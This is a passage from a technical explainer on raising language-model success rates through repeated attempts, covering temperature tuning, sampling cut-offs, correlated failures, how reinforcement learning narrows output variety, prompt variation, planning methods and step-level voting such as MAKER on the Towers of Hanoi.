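$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j}(1-p_{ij})^{k_j}$$

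They look for the $k_j$ that minimize this while adding up to the total number of attempts $k$. If the $k_j$ can be fractions, the problem is convex, which means any local minimum is also a global minimum. A computer can therefore solve it quickly and then search nearby for the best whole numbers.

The best spread of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% at some number of attempts, $k$. But most of this advantage disappeared when each $k$ had its own temperature, so that a system making five attempts could use a different setting from one making 500. Spreading attempts evenly over the whole range of temperatures, which needs no tuning, did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature.

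Part of the explanation is that splitting the attempts between temperatures leaves fewer for each question. Suppose two questions each have a 20% success rate at their own best temperature and almost no chance at the other's. If ten attempts are split evenly, each question gets five useful ones and is solved 67% of the time. If a temperature between the two gives a 12% success rate on both questions, all ten attempts are useful for both, and each is solved 72% of the time. If it gives only 8%, each is solved 57% of the time, and splitting is better. As a rule of thumb, splitting is better only when the in-between temperature gives less than half the peak success rate.

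Orly and colleagues found that most questions of similar difficulty share a temperature at which each keeps at least half of its peak success rate. This overlap shrinks slowly as questions get harder. They also claim that splitting attempts between temperatures when a single compromise temperature would be better does much more harm than the reverse mistake. This doesn't follow from their formula for two questions, in which both mistakes multiply the failure rate by the same factor when the gap in success rates is the same.

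The other part of the explanation concerns which questions matter for a given $k$. Easy questions get solved at almost any reasonable temperature, and the hardest stay unsolved at all of them. Orly and colleagues define the hardness of a question as

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success. An extra attempt helps most on questions whose hardness equals $k$. If $k=\alpha H$, the benefit of an extra attempt is $\alpha e^{1-\alpha}$ times this maximum. The benefit stays above about a third of the maximum while $\alpha$ is between 0.16 and 3.15. For ten attempts, these are the questions with success rates between about 1.6% and 27%. For a hundred attempts, they lie between about 0.16% and 3.1%.

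Changing $k$ therefore changes which questions determine the result, and the average best temperature changes with them. Within each band, one temperature suits most questions. An engineer can tune the temperature on a sample of tasks, using the planned number of attempts, and the sample's difficulty needn't closely match that of the real workload. When Orly and colleagues tuned on heavily distorted mixtures of easy and hard questions, about 90% of the resulting choices still lost less than 10% of the performance.

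This study tested small models on benchmarks of single questions rather than long agent tasks. The advice also can't be applied to models that ignore the user's temperature setting, such as Claude Sonnet 5.

Other sampler settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example at temperature 1, the option to deny the request has a probability of 1.9%. A top-p of 0.9 removes it because the other three options add up to 98.1%. A min-p of 0.1 also removes it because 1.9% is less than a tenth of the top option's 63.7%.

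These cut-offs keep occasional absurd tokens out of long outputs, which raises the success rate on many tasks, but they can also make a hard task impossible. If the correct step is to deny the request, about one attempt in 53 would do so without a cut-off, and none would once a cut-off is applied. An engineer who plans hundreds of retries with a reliable checker therefore has reason to use looser cut-offs than one who plans a single attempt.

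### Which failures come back

Retries work best against errors that arise by chance in sampling and do little against errors that the task itself triggers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) show how strongly failures can depend on details of the input. They replaced the names and numbers in grade-school mathematics problems with variables, generated about 100,000 versions of each problem, and tested three fairly small models on them.

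One problem asks how many of a juggler's balls are blue golf balls. With low reasoning effort, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls is 2/7. Given 168 balls, half of them golf balls, the model correctly wrote down 84 × 2/7 but got 12 instead of 24. In another problem, about a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, 86% of a Qwen mathematics model's failures came from versions with 1 cup of water. In those versions, the model tended to convert the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem doesn't call for. In a third problem, a single value accounted for 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures.

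These are the most striking cases. To measure concentration more generally, Kim and colleagues use a distance that is zero if failures are spread evenly over a variable's values and approaches one if they all fall on a single value out of many. Across the 17 model-problem pairs with enough failures to analyse, the distance for the most affected variable ranged from 0.21 to 0.98, with a median of 0.87.

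Taking a majority vote over more attempts concentrated the errors further, because the vote removed occasional errors and left those that most attempts share. In one problem, votes over 16 attempts still failed on 0.061% of versions for the Qwen model and 0.025% for gpt-oss. If each attempt failed independently 1% of the time on every version, a vote over 16 would fail roughly once in a trillion.

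Some kinds of error are also more likely to recur than others. *CausalDS* (2026) tested data-science agents on causal questions, running every combination of model and task three times. When a failure in the data-science work occurred at least once, it occurred in all three runs 51.9% of the time, compared with 35.6% for reasoning failures and 8.3% for failures of tools or the software environment. Failures in the data-science work affected roughly 14% of all runs. If they had been equally likely on every task, fewer than 1% of the affected tasks would have had them in all three runs.

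Plain retry therefore works well when a tool crashes but poorly when the analysis is wrong. It may also become less useful as models improve, since stronger models make fewer of the mistakes that retries fix most easily. The *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* found that invalidly formatted output caused 30% of the failures of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 7% for the 70-billion-parameter version and under 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many of the remaining failures were valid tool calls with the wrong arguments. These results cover only three models at temperature zero, so they are weak evidence for a trend.

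Liu and colleagues looked at whether attempts at the same task fail in the same way. They sampled five programs for each of 1,670 tasks from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model at temperature 0.8, and sorted the failures into six types, such as choosing the wrong function, passing it bad arguments or making an error in the surrounding code. They did this under five conditions, each giving the model a different amount of documentation. Depending on the condition, 38% to 53% of the tasks with at least one failure had more than one type of failure.

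To judge whether this is a lot, they shuffled the failure labels between tasks, keeping the number of failures on each task and the overall mix of types the same. After shuffling, between 61% and 80% of tasks showed several types of failure. Real failures on the same task were more alike than random assignment would produce, though far from identical. The automatic classifier agreed with human annotators on only about 84% of labels, so some of the variety may come from labelling errors that made identical failures look different.

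Attempts that fail with different types of error may still share a cause. Most of these tasks need a function that the model has probably never seen, so it may call the wrong function in one attempt and guess the arguments in another. The estimated chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds was 2.1% without documentation and 86.0% with full documentation. The gap is larger than it would be for tasks in general, because Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that the model had failed three times without documentation and that a stronger model could solve with it. But it illustrates that retrying with the same prompt can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

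### How training narrows the attempts

How much a model's attempts vary also depends on its training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it further in a stage called post-training. For mathematics and programming, post-training often uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and an update makes the successful ones more likely.

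Reinforcement learning rewards the success of single attempts, which can remove useful variety. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a 70% chance that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Training to predict text encourages the model to answer yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushes it towards always answering yes, because that gives the best chance of being right on one attempt. If the correct answer is no, every retry then fails, whereas ten attempts at the original proportions would have had a 97% chance of including at least one no.

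A small model trained on an arithmetic puzzle lost almost all variety in its outputs. The model sees three digits and has to pick one as the target, then combine the other two into an expression that equals it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a single attempt succeeded 79.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded was also 79.3%. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are, had fallen from 0.723 to 0.013, so the five attempts were nearly identical.

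Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether large models lose the ability to solve some problems in this way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them when both had many. To see how this can happen, suppose the original model solves each of 100 tasks 20% of the time, while the trained one solves 70 of them 90% of the time and the other 30 only 0.5% of the time.

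| Attempts | Coverage before training | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 63.2% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 70.7% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 70.9% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 76.7% |

In reply, Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reported that much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks produced a model that beat the original at many values of $k$ and solved some problems on which the original failed however many attempts it made. The two results are compatible because they come from different amounts and kinds of training, and together they suggest that narrowing is common but not inevitable.

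High coverage at large $k$ is also weak evidence of ability when the answer is a short number, because a model making hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. A more varied model has more chances to do so. This is less likely with Lean proofs and programs that are tested thoroughly. The trained model is still the better choice for most users, who make only one attempt or a few. The loss of coverage matters to those who can check answers easily and are willing to make many attempts.

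Several training methods are designed to preserve variety among a model's attempts. One rewards a group of attempts if any of them succeeds, which suits a system with a checker because it needs only one correct attempt. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhipeng Chen and colleagues in which this method also improved single attempts, because training concentrated on harder problems. Another method, DivPO, trains the model to prefer rare good answers to common bad ones.

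UpSkill, the method that Shah and colleagues propose, trains a model to follow several numbered strategies. A short prefix with a strategy number $z$ goes before each problem, and nobody specifies what the strategies should be. Besides the reward for correct answers, the model receives a reward for writing text that is typical of its number and untypical of the others:

$$\sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

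Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The denominator is the token's average probability over all the strategies. If a token has a probability of 60% under strategy 1 and 10% under each of four others, the average is 20%, and the reward for producing it under strategy 1 is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If all five strategies give the token the same probability, the reward is zero. After training, the system makes one attempt with each strategy number.

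Using a different strategy for each attempt can help even if the average success rate stays the same. Suppose five strategies solve a problem 90%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time. Their average is 26%, and five attempts at that rate would all fail 22% of the time. If each strategy is tried once, all five attempts fail only 6.6% of the time. In general, for a fixed average, the chance that all attempts fail is highest when the strategies are equally good at the problem.

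In the arithmetic puzzle, UpSkill raised the success rate over five attempts from 79.3% to 89.7%, but the single-attempt rate fell to 39.0%, so the method would suit only a system with a checker. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the single-attempt rate did not fall for the two larger models. The table shows how much each model's pass@k changed after this training.

| Model | Reward for correct answers only | With the strategy reward added |
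|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | +3.8% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +2.8% | +3.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | +5.2% | −9.8% |

The gains are small. On the Qwen 7B model, the results for the two rewards differ by at most 16 of the 500 test problems, and Shah and colleagues left out runs in which training went wrong. They suggest that the third model did worse because it is smaller and had already been through heavy training. This is a problem for the method, because models that have been through heavy reinforcement learning are the most likely to need their variety restored. Using more than five strategies didn't help. On the programming problems of HumanEval, models trained with the strategy reward on GSM8K generally did no better than those trained without it, and the Llama model did substantially worse than it had before any of this training.

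## Varying the prompt

An engineer who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt before each attempt. Unlike a plain retry, a new prompt can change the model's chance of success on a task. These changes differ greatly in how many shared failures they remove. Some affect only the wording, while others determine which algorithm the model uses.

### One task under six prompts

Suppose we ask a model for a Python function that returns each value that occurs more than once in a list, and it nearly always writes one that keeps a set of the values seen so far and reports any value already in the set. This function crashes when the list contains other lists, because Python sets can't hold them. Suppose also that the tests treat the number 1 and the logical value True as different, although they are equal in Python. The table shows what the model would probably write under six prompts and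 how each program would do on three kinds of input.

| Prompt | Likely program | Items are lists | Numbers mixed with text | 1 and True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Keeps a set of values seen | Crashes | Correct | Wrong |
| Paraphrase: "find entries that appear at least twice" | The same, with other variable names | Crashes | Correct | Wrong |
| Persona: "you are a meticulous engineer" | The same, with more comments | Crashes | Correct | Wrong |
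| Required algorithm: sort, then compare neighbours | Sorts the list first | Correct | Crashes | Wrong |
| Required algorithm: compare every pair | Two nested loops | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Hint: items may be lists, and 1 is not True | Two nested loops that also compare types | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The paraphrase and the persona still produce programs that use a set, which crash on the same input as the original. Sorting avoids that crash but causes another, because Python can't rank numbers against text. If the tests include inputs that trigger each crash, the set program and the sorting program both fail the task, though on different tests. Comparing every pair avoids both crashes but is slow on long lists. None of the required algorithms fixes the last error, because they all rely on Python's built-in equality check. The hint fixes it by adding a fact about the task that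 the other prompts leave out.

A paraphrase can also change the task by accident. Suppose the original prompt asks for each repeated value once, but the paraphrase says "list the repeated entries". For the list 3, 3, 3, the model's program may then wrongly return 3 twice, because two of the entries repeat an earlier one. When the original wording is unclear, such changes can help, because the attempts then interpret the task in several ways and one interpretation may match the tests.

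### Rewording the task

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of prompt variation. It compares plain retries with attempts that each had an altered prompt, on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In one experiment, the model under test, a second model or a pool of four models restated each HumanEval problem before the attempt. With ten attempts, the best of these three variants raised coverage by 6.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 7.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5% for GPT-4o mini and 13.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These are relative gains, so 8.5% would raise coverage from 80% to 86.8%. Back-translation, in which a model translates the problem into Chinese and back into English, gave GPT-4o mini a gain of 5.7%.

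The figures probably overstate what rewording does by itself. Picking the best of three variants for each model favours lucky results, especially on a benchmark of only 164 problems. Two of the variants also use restatements written by other models, which may clear up something the tested model would have misread.

The same researchers tested how closely the added text should relate to the problem. They had GPT-4o mini write 40 solutions per problem with one of five additions to the prompt: a baking tip, general advice on learning or problem-solving, an idea for solving the problem, a restatement of the problem, or an exact copy of it. Ideas raised coverage most, and restatements did less well. Baking tips and exact copies didn't help.

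### Different examples

Many prompts include solved examples. Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, varied the example in a task where Llama 3.1 8B guessed the star rating of 1,000 restaurant reviews. Each of five runs used a different example review with its rating, and the ensemble's answer was the median of the five guesses. The examples were either random or representative. To find representative ones, Niimi sorted 18,000 reviews into five clusters by meaning and took the review nearest the centre of each.

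| Examples | Temperature | Average accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Random | 1.5 | 66.2% | 71.8% |
| Representative | 0.8 | 70.7% | 71.4% |
| Representative | 1.5 | 61.0% | 76.2% |

A higher temperature made single runs worse with both kinds of example, but it improved the ensemble only with the representative ones. At the higher temperature, a single run with representative examples was right only 27.5% of the time, but the median of the runs was right 76.2% of the time because one outlier seldom moves a median. Niimi concludes that representative examples let an ensemble benefit from more randomness. The evidence is thin, since the study used only one set of five examples of each kind. Its significance tests show that the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of test reviews, but another random draw of examples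 might have done as well as the representative set.

Reordering the same examples is a smaller change because it adds no information. It can remove only errors that depend on where text appears in the prompt. *DIVERGE* (2026), a study of open-ended information seeking, includes a comparison method that shuffles retrieved documents for this reason.

### Personas and coding instructions

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried adding text to the prompt that didn't depend on the problem. Some prompts described the model as a persona, such as a perfectionist, a disruptor or a mentor. Others gave coding instructions, such as using a functional style without changeable variables, keeping memory use low, or writing tests before code. As a control, other prompts contained lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". GPT-4o mini made 100 attempts at each of about 400 basic Python problems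 from the MBPP benchmark.

| Addition to the prompt | Coverage after 100 attempts | Word similarity between solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 0.215 |
| Nonsense poem | 81.6% | 0.217 |
| Persona | 82.6% | 0.206 |
| Coding instruction | 89.9% | 0.163 |

With personas, the model solved about two more problems than with plain retry, and with the poem about two fewer, so personas had no larger an effect than nonsense. With coding instructions, it solved about 31 more. Unlike a persona, which describes an engineer's character, an instruction to use recursion or avoid changeable variables changes how the program works. Part of the gain may also come from unclear problem statements, since a wider range of programs covers more of the possible interpretations. The model writes about as many tokens with either kind of addition as without it.

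### Injected ideas

A system can first ask a model for several ways to solve a particular problem, then put one of them into the prompt of each attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini as the solver and 100 attempts per problem.

| Benchmark | No ideas | The model's own ideas | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (200 multiple-choice questions) | 78.5% | 83.5% | 87.0% |
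| MATH (100 problems) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval (164 problems) | 90.9% | 93.3% | 95.1% |

The largest gain is on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are easiest, so it is the least convincing. The gain on MATH is six problems. These runs also kept the temperature at 0.6. When each method used its best temperature on HumanEval, ideas from a second model beat plain retry by only 1.3%, and coding instructions by 2.6%.

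The study's theory explains why a mixture of prompts can beat repetition of one. Let $f_i$ be the chance that an attempt with prompt $i$ fails on a given task. If $N$ attempts use $N$ different prompts, they all fail with probability $f_1 f_2\cdots f_N$, and a standard inequality gives

$$f_1 f_2\cdots f_N \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{\,N}$$

The right-hand side is the average failure rate of a system that picks one prompt and uses it for all $N$ attempts. For two attempts, the inequality is the earlier result that a mixed pair does at least as well as the average of two repeated pairs. Suppose one prompt fails half the time on a task and another fails 90% of the time. If ten attempts use the same prompt, they all fail 0.1% of the time with the first and 34.9% with the second, an average of 17.5%. If each prompt gets five attempts, all ten fail 1.8% of the time, which is better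 than the average but worse than using the better prompt alone.

Wang, Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound on the share of tasks that stay unsolved:

$$P_{\text{div}}^{N}\;\le\;\frac{P_{\text{reg}}^{N}-P_{\text{reg}}^{\infty}}{1+C_N}+P_{\text{div}}^{\infty}$$

Here $P_{\text{reg}}^{N}$ and $P_{\text{div}}^{N}$ are the unsolved shares after $N$ attempts with one prompt and with varied prompts, and the terms marked $\infty$ are the shares that no number of attempts would solve. $C_N$ grows at least in proportion to $\mu^2N/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\mu$ measures how much the prompts change the logarithm of the failure rate and $\varepsilon$ measures how much worse than the original any one of them may be. A useful prompt therefore has to change the success rate a lot on individual tasks without lowering it overall. Exact copies of the problem change the rate too little on individual tasks,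 and baking tips lower it overall.

The theorem assumes that the prompts change the failure rate by some minimum amount on every solvable task. It takes an experiment to find out whether a given set of paraphrases does this. In one such experiment, using 50 or 100 different ideas worked clearly better than using the same idea in every attempt.

### A different plan for each attempt

The idea behind a program can decide whether an attempt succeeds before the model has written any code. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 competition problems, then 25 programs for each sketch. They left out problems that the model always or never solved. Once the sketch was fixed, success rates moved towards 0% or 100%, so programs from the same sketch tended to succeed or fail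 together.

Suppose a problem has ten plausible plans and two of them work. The model turns a working plan into a correct program 90% of the time and never succeeds with the others. If it picks one plan at random and uses it for ten attempts, all ten fail 80% of the time. If it picks a plan at random for each attempt, as a plain retry might, all ten fail 13.7% of the time. If the system requires the model to try each plan once, all ten fail only when both working plans fail, which happens 1% of the time. Requiring different plans helps even more when the model strongly favours a bad one. If it picks that plan 99% of the time and a working plan the other 1%, ten plain retries all fail 91% of the time, while trying each plan once still fails 1% of the time.

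Wang, Cassano and colleagues built on this finding with PlanSearch, a method for generating plans systematically. The model first writes three to six observations about the problem. The software then forms every combination of at most two of them, including the empty one, so four observations give 11 combinations. The model derives further observations from each combination, and the software combines these in the same way. For each resulting combination, the model describes a solution in words, writes a second one assuming the first is wrong, and translates both into code. This usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations are false, but they are meant to push the model towards plans it would otherwise rarely try.

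The next table gives coverage after 200 attempts on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. IdeaSearch is a simpler version in which the model describes one solution in words before writing each program.

| Model | Plain retry | IdeaSearch | PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
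| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single attempt, because unusual plans take the place of the plan the model is most likely to produce, which is often right. In one set of results, it didn't clearly beat plain retries until the fourth attempt. Each attempt also uses more tokens, since the model writes a plan as well as the program.

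Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of approaches. They chose 469 mathematics problems, each with at least three workable approaches, and had three small or older models write solutions by each approach. They then compared sets of solutions of equal size and equal average quality. Sets that used more approaches had higher coverage. The baseline was sets in which every solution followed one prescribed approach, like the case above where all ten attempts share a plan. Plain retry already mixes approaches to some extent, so the gain over it may be smaller. They also trained a model to look for several approaches, which helped mainly on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives.

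### Several answers in one response

A system can also ask for several answers in a single response. While writing the third answer, the model has the first two in its context and can avoid repeating them, so the answers are no longer independent given the task. They can do better than independent attempts, but if the model misreads the task in the first answer, it may repeat that mistake in the others.

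Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The model writes the probabilities as text, and they may not match the ones the decoder uses. A system with a checker doesn't need to pick one answer this way, because it can test the whole list.

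Asking for probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o named 92.8% of the valid answers after the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. *DIVERGE* applies verbalized sampling to newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, but also on open-ended questions, and naming many valid answers is a different skill from finding the one correct answer to a hard problem.

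For hard problems, it may be better to request several plans in one response and make a separate attempt with each. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, tested this on competition mathematics with two small reasoning models from the Qwen3 family. A planner writes four short outlines, and the reasoning model attempts the problem once with each. For 64 attempts, the system repeats the procedure 16 times. Reasoning models made poor planners because they started solving the problem instead of listing approaches, so the researchers used the corresponding base models, which had not had the reasoning training. They also trained a version of the planner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever at least one of the four attempts succeeded.

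The results below appear to come from 90 problems from the AIME, an American school competition. The planner and solver are the same size in each case.

| Solver and method | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, plain retry | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| With untrained planner | 25.2% | 57.8% |
| With trained planner | 27.5% | 62.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, plain retry | 37.2% | 65.6% |
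| With untrained planner | 31.6% | 66.7% |
| With trained planner | 39.8% | 70.0% |

The untrained planner lowered the larger solver's success rate on single attempts by 5.6 points but helped it solve one more of the 90 problems. The trained planner improved both figures. The solvers followed their outlines only about 70% of the time, according to GPT-5-mini as judge. In one example, the outline called for treating a game as a graph, but the solver solved it another way. Giving a solver a different plan therefore doesn't guarantee a different approach, and a system that depends on the difference has to check the finished attempt.

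### Whether the gains persist in stronger models

Stronger models leave fewer problems unsolved, so the percentage gains from varying the prompt shrink even if the method works equally well. Counting unsolved problems avoids this. The counts below are calculated from the coverage that Wang, Chen and colleagues report for Qwen 2.5 models after 100 attempts at the 164 problems of HumanEval.

| Model size | Unsolved without ideas | With the model's own ideas | With ideas from several models |
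|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 32 billion | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 72 billion | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Ideas from several models removed at least half of the remaining failures at every model size, although for the largest model that means only three problems. A model's own ideas helped the smallest model a great deal but did not help the largest. A strong model's attempts may already include most of the ideas it can produce, while other models can still add new ones.

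PlanSearch removed about 48% of the failures that remained after plain retry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 5% with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. A reasoning model can try and discard several plans within a single attempt, so an outside planner may have less to add. Wu and colleagues found larger gains on reasoning models in 2026, but their models were small and had only 10,000 tokens per attempt, which limits how many plans they could try. The gains are therefore not limited to the models of 2024, but none of these experiments tested a leading model of 2026.

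### How similar failures can go with higher coverage

The gains in coverage seem to conflict with the negligible effect of personas, and with a comparison of code from twelve models in which the prompt's style hardly changed which tests failed. Part of the explanation is that changing a prompt's style has a different effect from changing its content. In the duplicates task, the program still uses a set when the prompt gives a new persona, but not when it requires a different algorithm.

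A difference between prompts that is too small to notice in single attempts can determine whether a long series of attempts succeeds. Suppose a hard task has a 1% success rate with one prompt and 5% with another. If an evaluator tries each prompt once, both attempts fail 94% of the time, making the prompts look interchangeable. A hundred attempts with the first prompt have a 37% chance of all failing, but splitting them evenly between the two prompts reduces that chance to less than 5%.

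This works only with a checker, because only about 3% of the hundred answers are correct and they could easily lose a vote. Wang, Chen and colleagues found no consistent gain on MATH from varied prompts when a vote chose the answer. Lee and colleagues did find that votes improved with more approaches, but they had selected problems that several approaches can solve, so correct attempts using different approaches could add up to a majority.

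## Breaking the task into parts

All the methods so far repeat the whole task, so one mistake near the end of a long attempt wastes the work before it. An engineer can instead split the task into steps, then retry, check or vote on each step. A system can also solve the whole task several times, splitting it differently each time, so that a mistake caused by one split doesn't recur in the others. Researchers have tested voting on each step much more thoroughly than varying the split.

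### Retrying and voting on single steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. One pass succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If a checker tests only the finished work, the system needs 2.7 passes on average to get one that succeeds, or about 270 steps. If a checker tests every step and the system repeats only the ones that fail, it needs about 101 steps.

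Without a step checker, the system can take a vote at each step. If three voters each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability $3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3$, or about 0.03%, and all 100 steps succeed 97% of the time.

Now suppose a fifth of each step's 1% failure rate is shared by all three voters, as in the common-shock model. All three then fail together on 0.2% of steps, and on the other steps each fails independently about 0.8% of the time. The vote fails on 0.22% of steps, and the chain succeeds only 80% of the time. More than 90% of the vote's failures come from the shared part, which extra voters can't remove.

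| Method | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, no vote | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| Three-way vote, independent errors | 97.1% | 74.2% |
| Three-way vote, a fifth of the failure rate shared | 80.3% | 11.1% |
| Unlimited votes, a fifth of the failure rate shared | 81.9% | 13.5% |

Anchan and Sen (2026) calculate in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that a chain of a million steps has a reasonable chance of finishing only if the vote fails on no more than about one step in a million and passing work from one step to the next is about as reliable.

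Real agent work is harder to retry than this arithmetic suggests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A retry can't unsend the message, so a check has to come before the action. The number of steps also isn't fixed, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

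Checking each step can also miss errors. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) points out that an action may look reasonable on its own and still take the run off course, with consequences that appear only several steps later. But judging steps by final results alone works badly in long chains. In an example from *The Critical Horizon* (2026), each later step erases a tenth of the evidence about an earlier one, so even a million final results are enough to assess only about the last 110 steps.

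### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents MAKER, a system that uses an extreme form of step-level voting. The researchers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of 2025 that wrote out the whole solution in one response mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

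MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, but no earlier history. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with one move and the resulting positions, which the software passes to the next call.

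For each step, the system samples replies until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. If the correct answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, its lead rises or falls by one with each vote until it reaches $k$ or $-k$. This is the classic gambler's ruin problem, and the correct answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

All $s$ steps have to succeed, so the chance of a perfect run is

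$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With one error per thousand replies, a 20-disk run has practically no chance of success at $k=1$, a 35% chance at $k=2$ and a 99.9% chance at $k=3$. To reach a target probability $t$, the system needs a lead of

$$k_{\min}=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\left((1-p)/p\right)}\right\rceil$$

which grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if one reply in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would give a million-step run about a 98% chance.

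Before counting a vote, MAKER discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and samples a new one. Its format check also rejects positions that don't list all 20 disks exactly once. Most systems try to repair malformed replies, but Meyerson and colleagues suspected that bad formatting and long answers are signs of confused reasoning. In one example, the model misread which disks were free to move, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated itself until it hit the 2,048-token limit. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

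Overlong replies were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but discarding suspicious replies did more to reduce shared errors. The researchers measured shared errors by counting the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run would have only one or two such steps. The count was much higher than that when the software accepted long replies and repaired their formatting, and it fell when the software discarded such replies.

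If $c$ is the price of one reply and $v$ is the share of replies that survive the discarding, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost}\approx\frac{c\,s\,k}{v\,(2p-1)}$$

Each vote increases the correct answer's lead by $2p-1$ on average, so the expected number of votes per step is $k/(2p-1)$. If one reply in a thousand is wrong and few are discarded, the 20-disk puzzle takes about 3.15 million replies.

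Voting on larger blocks costs more, because two long replies seldom match exactly. In the formula, using blocks of $m$ steps multiplies the cost by $1/p^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, this factor is 2.7 for blocks of 100 steps and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

The formula also helps to choose a model. Meyerson and colleagues picked GPT-4.1 mini, which had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models they tested, although others were cheaper per token or more accurate. With $k=3$, the run finished without an error. Almost every step took only a few votes, but one took 18. In the wrong replies on that step, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk.

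An earlier test for shared errors gave weaker evidence than the full run. The researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. At one error per thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten errors, so even if a tenth of them were shared, there would be a one-in-three chance of seeing no overlap. Under the common-shock model, that level of sharing would leave about 100 steps of the full puzzle that voting could not correct.

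### Where step voting fails

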